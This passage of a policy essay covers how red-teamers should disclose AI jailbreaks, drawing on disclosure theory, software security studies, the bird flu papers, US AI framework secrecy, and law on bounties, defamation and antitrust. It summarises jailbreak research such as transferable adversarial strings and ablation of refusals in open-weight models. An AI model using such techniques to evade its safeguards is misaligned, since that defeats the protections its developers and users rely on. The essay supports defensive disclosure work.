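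*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a case that shows how to use the model. Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Publication probably helped attackers a lot, because any tenant or hotel guest has an ordinary key and a lock to practice on. Most burglars presumably didn't know the trick already, though some may have. Defenders could benefit too, because thousands of building managers could now decide whether to keep using master keys. But Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving them up, and replacing locks is slow and expensive.

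If both effects were large, the case falls under information sharing, but nobody could have reached every building manager without also reaching thieves. A partial release might have worked better. A manager deciding whether to replace the locks needs to know that one ordinary key can compromise the whole building. Few managers need instructions for the attack, though lock designers might.

Swire's model is reliable only if the guesses put into it are good. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, admired the paper but thought Swire underestimated how hard it is to tell what attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will keep a secret that attackers have already worked out. Swire agreed that what attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

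The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to treating computers and physical objects alike, because people notice a stolen chair but may never notice a hack. He also argued that attackers can run a program as often as they need to. Swire later replied that they can't always do this when the program runs on someone else's system. A chatbot falls between these two cases, because anyone with an account can probe it repeatedly, but the developer can log the attempts and close the account.

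### Are AI flaws harder to fix?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed the standard arguments for disclosing software flaws. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding OpenAI's was futile. OpenAI released the full model in November.

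Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software was misleading. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw and can be installed automatically. AI misuse often exploits ordinary human habits instead. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognize each other by voice, which no patch can change. Detection software may not help much either, since attackers can train their AI to evade it and companies may not want to monitor every call.

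They concluded, tentatively, that publication would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse.

Their argument applies less well to jailbreaks. They were writing mainly about research that criminals could use against other people, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in a product. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can update the model to fix the flaw for every customer at once. The evidence on whether developers do this quickly is mixed.

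Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), collected jailbreaks that people had posted online. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online, where OpenAI could have found it, for more than 240 days. But Peng and colleagues showed in *Rapid Response* (2024) that a filter can learn from very few examples. After seeing one example of each kind of jailbreak, their best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15.

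This suggests that giving the developer a working example can help a lot if somebody at the company acts on it, though a filter that blocks one jailbreak may still miss the next. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But they had become harder to find. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

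A jailbreak developed on one company's model can also work on another's, which slows repairs because several companies have to act. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to develop strings of text that stop models from refusing requests. The strings worked on up to 87% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% to GPT-4, but on only about 2% to Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now very old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's. But the large differences in success rates are a good reason to test each model separately before claiming that a jailbreak is universal.

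Open-weight models come closest to what Shevlane and Dafoe feared, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. However, open weights can also make publishing a jailbreak less harmful. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues turned off refusals in 13 open-weight chat models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity. Someone who can do that has little use for a jailbreak, so publishing one may fall under Swire's "public domain". The exception is a jailbreak that also works on a more capable model that only its developer runs.

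### Does publishing speed up repairs or attacks?

The best data come from software, and they show that publishing speeds up both. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly companies fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a company that hadn't released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. The study was observational, so some of the difference could reflect which flaws people chose to disclose, though the effect also appeared in a second set of data.

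Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to record attempted break-ins. They found that releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. The likely reason is that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. A fix to a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers reveals much less about the flaw, and users don't have to install anything.

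*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) is the closest study to the question of how much detail to release. It compared attacks on flaws that researchers fully disclosed with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, but it didn't change the total number of attacks. The effect of full disclosure was stronger when researchers were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy security teams.

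Keeping quiet doesn't prevent attacks, though. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. A small number of skilled attackers had been using these flaws in secret, for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, many others began using them too, and the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

No comparable study of jailbreaks appears to exist. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, publication would probably put pressure on a slow developer but also attract less skilled attackers. Leaving out the working prompt should reduce the number of those attackers more than it reduces the pressure, because a success rate alone can embarrass a developer.

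### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died.

In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Officials would give the details to scientists and health agencies that needed them. The board feared that someone could use the full papers to make a dangerous virus. Critics replied that laboratories needed the mutations to recognize a dangerous strain in the wild, and that hiding them would slow work on vaccines.

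The plan failed largely because there was no system for choosing the readers. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing the full papers after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up such a system quickly. Another obstacle was American export rules, which can be stricter about private emails than about open publication.

In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and backed Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, which made the work look less alarming. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which lasted about a year.

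Some board members still thought full publication was a mistake, and the lack of known misuse doesn't prove them wrong. AI testers should find trusted readers before they have something dangerous to share.

### What secrecy costs

A dispute over the White House's rules for testing AI models shows what can go wrong when too little is public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order classified the tests of the models' hacking abilities and the threshold for which models to cover. It didn't classify the framework governing the process, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and outside observers expected to see its details.

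On August 4 the White House went over the finished framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it. An official had told Axios the day before that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune (2026), which found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

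The government gave fuller reasons after a nonprofit sued for the records on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) describes the suit. The government first released 132 pages, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that almost everything of interest in them was blacked out. On October 30, the government refused to release any part of 30 more records, including the seven-page framework.

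According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited a cybersecurity law, confidential business information and the privacy of internal advice. Most of the records were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

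Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer could train its model to do well on a published test, and hackers might target partners that have early access to a powerful model. A commentator at Semafor thought the government would want to keep its findings about offensive hacking private anyway, though he noted that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods. A hacker would gain little from knowing which models the framework covers or how to appeal, so by Swire's reasoning the government should publish those parts.

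Twenty-eight groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked for roughly this in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions but wanted the standards, requirements and structure published. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and leave Congress to write laws without seeing it.

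The most obvious problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't check the government's claims. If officials announce that a model passed, the public won't know what passing means, and even the companies may be unsure. The White House wouldn't let people at the August meeting photograph or scan the document, so they essentially had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One source said the definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

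Secrecy also makes others more likely to repeat a mistake. According to WIRED's reporting, quoted in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026), smaller startups and outside researchers did not know how the government was handling the risks. In June the administration had reportedly told its testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd, a Republican, protested to the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026), arguing that open findings help later researchers and asking the administration to allow publication where possible.

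Finally, whoever decides which findings stay secret can release only the convenient ones. Budd praised the center for exposing security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Those reports are useful to anyone thinking of using DeepSeek, but if a government published only the flaws of foreign models, readers couldn't tell whether American ones were any better.

Companies have the same temptation. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes between secrecy that protects a system and secrecy that protects a market position. Outsiders find it hard to tell which is which, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed, so a publisher who withholds something should say which reason applies.

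### Choices between everything and nothing

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can publish their basic results without the detailed ones, or the details without the code or an easy-to-use tool. Each helps different people. An expert attacker may need only the idea, whereas a novice needs something that works as soon as it is copied. A jailbreak prompt is unusual because it can be both the idea and the tool. The main options for a jailbreak are:

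| Release | What readers get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Working prompts, methods and scores | Anyone can copy the attack |
| Detailed report | Methods, scores and safe excerpts, but no working prompts | A skilled reader may rebuild the attack |
| Summary | The kind of flaw, the models affected and how serious it is | Readers have to trust the tester |
| Vetted readers | The full evidence, under an agreement | Someone has to choose the readers, and one of them may leak it |

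A tester can combine these by publishing a detailed report and giving the prompts only to a few people who can check them. She can also release more later, once the developers have had time to fix the flaw. Sometimes a very small cut is enough. Volkswagen's dispute with researchers who had found a way to start its cars ended when their paper was published with one sentence removed.

For chemical and biological tests, a standard called STREAM helps testers decide what a detailed report should include. McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. They wrote it mainly for developers' reports on new models, but outside testers can use it too. It asks the publisher to explain:

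- which threat the test is meant to measure, and what an example question looks like;
- how the testers graded the answers;
- which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to get its best performance;
- how the model scored, how uncertain that score is and how people did on the same test;
- how the results affected the publisher's conclusion about the risk.

Very little of this information would help someone make a weapon. The example question is the most sensitive item, but a tester can choose a mild example or leave it out and explain why. STREAM was designed for tests of what a model knows, so a report on a jailbreak also needs figures on how well the safeguards worked.

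### How much the invented researcher should publish

Besides her scores and the edited excerpt, the researcher should publish the names and versions of the models, the test dates and the chemist's grading criteria. These details would let readers judge how serious the problem is without helping anyone repeat the attack.

The pattern itself falls under information sharing in Swire's model. Publishing it would help attackers a lot, since it takes no skill to use and works on three companies' models. It would also help defenders, but the main defenders are the three developers, and she can reach them all privately. She is in a much better position than Blaze, who couldn't have contacted every building manager. She could also offer the pattern to a government AI institute, which could confirm her results and check whether other companies' models have the same flaw.

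Before deciding to withhold the pattern, she should check whether it is already on public jailbreak forums. If it has been there for months, withholding it protects very few people, and publishing it might help smaller companies test their own products. She shouldn't assume that criminals know about it just because it seemed easy to find.

In public, she can describe the flaw in general terms, for example by saying that the models fail to recognize some harmful requests when a user rewords them. She may find it hard to judge whether a more specific description reveals too much, because she already knows the pattern. To check, she can show the draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the pattern and ask him to recreate it, using a harmless request that the models normally refuse. If he manages it in an afternoon, she should cut the description further. The test puts his account at risk too, so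 he should read the terms of service first.

If the pattern also works on an open-weight model, no fix will reach copies people have already downloaded. Companies that offer that model to customers can add their own filters, so she should warn them. She should still hold back the exact wording while the three developers work on a fix.

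## Choosing whom to tell first and how long to wait

The hypothetical researcher is withholding her prompt pattern from publication so that three developers can fix the flaw. She still has to decide how to tell them, how long to give them, and what to do if one never answers. Software security has a standard approach called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed or announced delay.

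### How software researchers do it

The finder sends a private report to the company that makes the software, and the company acknowledges it. Its engineers triage the report by reproducing the flaw and deciding how urgent it is, then write and release a fix. Then the company, the finder or both publish an account of the flaw.

If the company doesn't answer, the finder can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) for help. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if criminals are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It gives the company the finder's name unless she asks it not to. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, also from CERT/CC, adds that CERT/CC can decline a case, and that the 45 days start with its first attempt to reach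 the company, even if the company never replies.

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for companies that receive vulnerability reports, covers how to take in reports and tell users about fixes, but it leaves the deadline to the parties. ISO (2018) lists it as current after a review in 2024, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, says a revision has begun. The standard is voluntary, so a tester can't enforce it, but she can cite it to a developer that has no process for such reports.

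Deadlines are getting shorter because of AI. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software, used to allow 90 days for a fix and up to 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the extra 30 days had ended, because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team also thinks other people are more likely to find the same bug while the company is still working on it. Project Zero is cutting the deadline in stages because software companies warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws.

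| Who sets the deadline | Time before publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic, for software flaws it reports to others from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for the rest |
| Transluce, for security flaws in public AI systems | Generally no more than 60 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reasons as Project Zero. CERT/CC's policy still says that going below 45 days "won't realistically help the problem", because large organizations already struggle to meet that deadline. Both could be right about different flaws. A shorter deadline helps if the company can move faster and attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, but both conditions are hard to judge from outside the company.

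AI has also made it riskier to announce that a flaw exists. In 2025 Project Zero began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) argued that this wouldn't help attackers because the team would withhold all technical details. But Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw once he told them roughly what it was about. The researcher planned to ask a colleague to recreate her pattern from her public description. She should also run this test with an AI agent, preferably an open-weight model on her own computer so that the draft stays there.

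### Why AI findings don't fit the process

Software engineers usually agree on what counts as a bug, but it can be unclear whether a chatbot's answer is a flaw or what the developer intended. For example, a developer may have decided to allow explanations of how nerve agents affect the body, which are useful to medical students. Transluce treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific fix is feasible. It decides case by case whether to warn developers about other flaws. Publishing at once can make sense for a chatbot that encourages delusions, because the warning helps people choose a safer product and helps criminals very little.

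Results also vary between runs. The researcher's pattern worked on the first model in 34 of 50 tries, or 68%. An engineer who tries it once has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a refusal, and may then close the report. Even after 50 tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%. The researcher should send the counts and the exact settings, and ask the developer to run the test at least 50 times.

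The same problem makes it hard to tell when the flaw is gone. If the developer changes the model and the pattern then fails 50 times in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The developer may also have blocked her wording without fixing the weakness behind it. Transluce sometimes withholds some of its attack prompts from developers so it can use them later to test the fix. Project Zero's new policy seems well suited to jailbreaks because it sets a publication date that doesn't depend on the fix, which avoids arguments over whether the fix is good enough.

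Finally, several developers may share a flaw. If one announces a fix, attackers may learn what to try on the others. The same problem arises when many software products use the same component, and ISO published guidance on it in 2022. OpenAI proposed its own process in October 2026, after two months of coordinating repairs to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the people who maintain the software first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then warn organizations that can protect others. Governments are told next, then a wider circle of companies, and the public when the patch ships.

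Under OpenAI's proposal, the maintainers would decide whom to tell early based on each organization's role in protecting people, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each would get only the detail its job requires. On that basis, the three developers and perhaps a government AI institute should get the researcher's full pattern, while a company that builds on one of the models may need only a warning. But nobody runs this process for three competing chatbots, as PHP's maintainers can for PHP.

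### The 2025 proposals

Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors tried to fill that gap in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes that paper's three proposals.

Testers would follow a checklist for good-faith research and file a standard flaw report. In it, they would identify the system, give the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw and list which of the developer's policies the output violates. For flaws in a model's answers, they would also include statistics on how often the flaws appear.

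Developers would run a disclosure program covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They would publish rules of engagement for testers and promise not to take legal action against those who follow them. They would also let people report anonymously and stay in touch while the company investigates. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow this.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel say many researchers currently either don't report what they find or tell only one developer.

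The center is the most useful of these ideas for the hypothetical researcher and the hardest to build. It would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so it would need excellent security. Developers would also have to accept its deadlines, even for behavior they don't consider a flaw.

Progress since then has been uneven. HackerOne's safe harbor commits companies that adopt it not to sue. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy, which is partly why Transluce wrote one. CERT/CC has handled some jailbreak reports but usually deals with software flaws.

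The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026 by a group of technology companies called the Open Secure AI Alliance, is the nearest thing to shared infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, and the alliance would analyze the reports and notify others. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) noted that SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose damaging details about themselves. SAFE is also designed around incidents, so an outsider with a jailbreak would still have to contact each developer herself.

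### Setting a deadline without seeming to extort

Writing "fix this or I'll publish" can look like a threat. Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send a threat across state lines to harm someone's property or reputation in order to extort money or anything else of value. Announcing a publication date isn't extortion if the sender wants nothing for herself, but it becomes risky when the deadline comes with a request for payment, a job or a consulting contract.

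Project Zero's standard notice is an example of how to avoid this. According to Project Zero (2019), each report to a company included the sentence "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." Project Zero then explained when the report would become public, and demanded nothing.

The researcher could write something similar: "I plan to publish a report on February 8, 2027. It will describe this flaw without the working prompts. I am not asking for payment." If a developer offers money anyway, she should talk to a lawyer before discussing the offer.

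### Bug bounties that buy silence

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw, and its rules may require the tester to keep the flaw secret. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, and its rules put all prompts, answers and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's similar program, described earlier, requires secrecy even about jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic will soon give other companies 30 days to fix serious software flaws, so it is hard to see why its own bounty hunters should have no date after which they can publish.

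Secrecy can be reasonable when the prompts would help someone make a weapon. A tester should still check four things before submitting:

- whether the ban covers only what she submits or everything she knows about the flaw;
- whether it ends on a fixed date or when the company fixes the flaw;
- whether it applies even if the company rejects her report and pays nothing;
- whether she can still warn other developers.

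A bounty program's confidentiality terms matter most when developers share a flaw, because accepting one company's terms could stop the researcher from telling the other two developers. CERT/CC advises people to consider any nondisclosure agreement before reporting a vulnerability to it. The researcher can avoid the problem by writing to each developer's security or safety contact instead of using the bounty form, as long as that contact doesn't impose the same terms.

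Paying a bounty doesn't make a cover-up lawful. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The hackers later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony.

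### The subway card case

Telling a company in advance also gives it time to go to court. In *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), three MIT students planned to speak at the DEF CON hacker conference about weaknesses in Boston's subway fare cards. They advertised the talk with the line "Want free subway rides for life?" They met transit officials less than a week before the talk and said they would leave out key details.

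The transit authority sued on a Friday. On Saturday a federal judge barred the students from giving out information that would materially help anyone attack the fare system, and they canceled Sunday's talk. The order achieved very little, because the organizers had already handed out the slides at the conference and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court papers.

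Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. The authority had relied on a part of the CFAA about transmitting harmful code or information to a computer, and the judge thought that part was unlikely to cover speaking to an audience. His reasoning should help anyone presenting an AI finding, though a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

The students won in court, but they missed their slot at the conference. Earlier notice might have let the authority object sooner, but it would also have weakened the authority's claim that only an emergency order could protect the subway. A tester with a fixed conference date should contact the developer months ahead and have a lawyer available in the week before the talk.

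### Laws that protect or require sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies and individuals from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the act also limits disclosure under freedom of information law and lets people share material with the government without giving up legal privilege.

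The Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Congress has let it lapse and then renewed it more than once since its original ten-year term ended in 2025. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years but the Senate version wouldn't. Senator Rand Paul has insisted on limits on a federal cybersecurity agency that he accuses of threatening free speech. Anyone relying on the Act should check that it is in force on the day they share information.

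Even then, the Act may not cover a jailbreak. It protects information about defeating "security controls", which it defines as measures protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. A prompt that makes an AI assistant leak a customer's email easily fits that definition, but one that gets chemical advice out of a chatbot leaves the system and its data intact, so a court might well decide that it doesn't fit. The Act also doesn't override contracts, so it wouldn't excuse a breach of the terms of service or a nondisclosure agreement.

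Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers, but not the people who find flaws, to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

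The Act covers products such as phone apps, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a website. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting* (2026) says the exploitation must be by a malicious actor, so the researcher's own tests wouldn't trigger the duty to report. If she sends a developer evidence that criminals are using her pattern, the developer's 24-hour reporting deadline may start to run, provided that the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act.

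### When competitors compare notes

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition unreasonably, and exchanging sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement. Developers that share a jailbreak and its fix are at little risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further with an express exemption, but *Senate continuing resolution includes CISA 2015 reauthorization, reversing reductions in force* (Friedman, 2025) noted that this protection disappeared when the Act lapsed.

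The risk grows if the companies also discuss prices, customers or launch dates, or agree on how to respond. Suppose three developers read a report of a flaw they share and jointly promise to delay their next models until they fix it. The delay might make everyone safer, but that may not excuse what looks like an agreement among competitors to hold back products. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Each developer can avoid this legal risk by deciding on its own to delay a launch after reading the report.

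The large American developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members signed an agreement in 2025 to share vulnerabilities and threats. An outside tester can't count on the Forum to circulate her report, since she isn't a party to the agreement. She runs little antitrust risk by sending the same facts to all three companies, because she doesn't compete with them. But she shouldn't pass their release plans between them or arrange a joint delay.

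### A schedule for the invented researcher

Suppose she reports the flaw on Monday, December 7, 2026, and developer C never answers. She sets a nine-week deadline. That leaves about two weeks to try to reach each company and then more than 45 days for CERT/CC, with a little slack for the holidays.

| Date | What she does |
|---|---|
| December 7 | Sends each developer its own encrypted report, with the pattern, the model version, her counts and the publication date. She says that two other companies have the same flaw. She also offers the pattern to a government AI institute. |
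| December 14 | A and B have acknowledged the report. She tries C again through a different published contact and saves a copy of every message. |
| December 22 | C has been silent for 15 days, the point at which Anthropic's new policy turns to an outside coordinator. She asks CERT/CC for help with C. |
| January 11 | Asks A and B for progress. A says it has fixed the flaw, so she gets written permission to retest it, using 50 tries and some variants she held back. B asks for time until March. |
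| January 25 | Sends all three a draft and asks for factual corrections and a short statement. CERT/CC normally does this one to two weeks before publication. |
| February 8 | Publishes the report without the pattern. It gives the dates of her messages to C and says that she received no reply. |
| March 8 | Checks whether B has finished and decides whether anyone else needs the pattern. |

She doesn't need to move the February date for B, because the report won't contain the working prompts and she can keep withholding them until March or later. If her draft revealed more, a short extension would be sensible, but only if B explained what it was doing and named a new date. If CERT/CC takes the case, she agrees by default to follow its disclosure policy, so she should tell it about the February 8 date at the start.

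C's silence doesn't oblige her to stay silent, but it means the pattern probably still works on C's model. That is a strong reason to keep the wording private even after the other two companies have fixed their models. She can also warn companies that build products on C's model, without giving them the pattern.

Two events would change the plan. If someone posts the pattern or uses it to cause harm, she should tell all three developers that day and consider publishing a warning within a week, since Anthropic allows seven days for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a developer sends a legal threat, she should stop testing its model and show the threat to a lawyer before replying.

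## Wording a report so that it withstands a lawsuit

By February 8 the hypothetical researcher has dealt with hacking law, contracts and dangerous content, but the three developers could still sue over her claims about their models. She can't stop a company from filing a weak case, but her lawyer has a better chance of ending it early if her report is hard to prove false.

### What the company would have to prove

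Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In the United States, a company that sues over a matter of public concern, such as the safety of a popular chatbot, generally has to prove that the statement is false and that the publisher was at fault. A public figure, which probably includes any large AI developer in a dispute about its models' safety, must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, whether or not it acted out of spite. A little-known startup might only have to show that the publisher was careless.

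Product disparagement, also called business disparagement, covers false statements about what a company sells. The company normally has to show that the statement cost it money, for example by naming customers who left.

Truth is a defense to both claims, and small errors don't matter if the substance is right. The First Amendment also protects opinions, but adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect a sentence that implies a false fact. The researcher can safely write "I think these safeguards are inadequate" below her test results, because readers can see what she based it on. But "I think the company faked its safety tests" is a factual accusation, even with "I think" in front of it.

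English law is tougher on publishers, who have to prove that what they wrote was true. But a company can't sue unless the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, and responsible publication in the public interest is a defense. Another defense covers peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals, but not blog posts or preprints.

### Two product tests that ended up in court

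In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the nonprofit Consumers Union, wrote in a review of a Bose loudspeaker that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the sound actually moved along the wall between the speakers, and that the engineer who helped write the review must have known the difference.

An appeals court reversed the judgment, and in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984) the Supreme Court agreed. It held that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves. The engineer had insisted at trial that his wording was accurate, and the trial judge hadn't believed him. But the justices thought that he had described the sound badly, and that his refusal to admit the mistake years later didn't prove he had known about it at the time.

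This is reassuring for a tester who miscounts a few answers, but not for one who notices the mistake before publication and leaves it in. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that the Supreme Court never squarely decided whether the actual malice standard applies to product disparagement, because Bose didn't contest the standard on appeal. The Ninth Circuit left the same question open in 2003, in a suit by Suzuki against the same magazine.

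The Suzuki case is the more useful warning for red-teamers. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* told readers that the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, rolled over too easily. Suzuki had evidence that the car tipped only after the testers changed the magazine's usual course, which it had completed without tipping. Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, denied rigging the test, but the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that it had. The parties settled in 2004. Consumers Union paid nothing and said it had never meant that the car rolled over easily in routine driving.

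Red-teamers routinely change a test while running it, because they find jailbreaks by rewording a prompt until it works. This is not dishonest if the report explains it.

### When the publisher sells a competing model

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had agreed to run on each other's models. A developer that published tests of a competitor's model without such an agreement would also have to consider false-advertising law. The federal Lanham Act lets a company sue over false or misleading statements about its products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The company doesn't have to prove that the advertiser was dishonest or even careless. If an advertiser claims that tests prove something, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it.

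A technical paper is legally safer than an advertisement. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that a competitor had sponsored and that favored the competitor's product. A federal appeals court in New York threw out the suit, treating conclusions drawn from genuine data on an unsettled scientific question much like opinions. A bar chart at a product launch is unlikely to get the same treatment. A developer that compares its model with a competitor's should therefore test both under the same conditions, publish the full method and claim no more in its marketing than the paper shows.

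The same advice applies to a startup that publishes a jailbreak and sells a filter to block it. The hypothetical researcher sells nothing, so the Lanham Act is unlikely to affect her.

### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

A company can use a hopeless lawsuit to wear down a critic with legal bills. Lawyers call this a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), and many US states have laws to stop it. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue or from the research behind it. The company must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

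These laws have large gaps:

- They don't cover federal claims. A company that adds a hacking or Lanham Act claim can keep that part of the case alive until the judge rules on an ordinary motion to dismiss.
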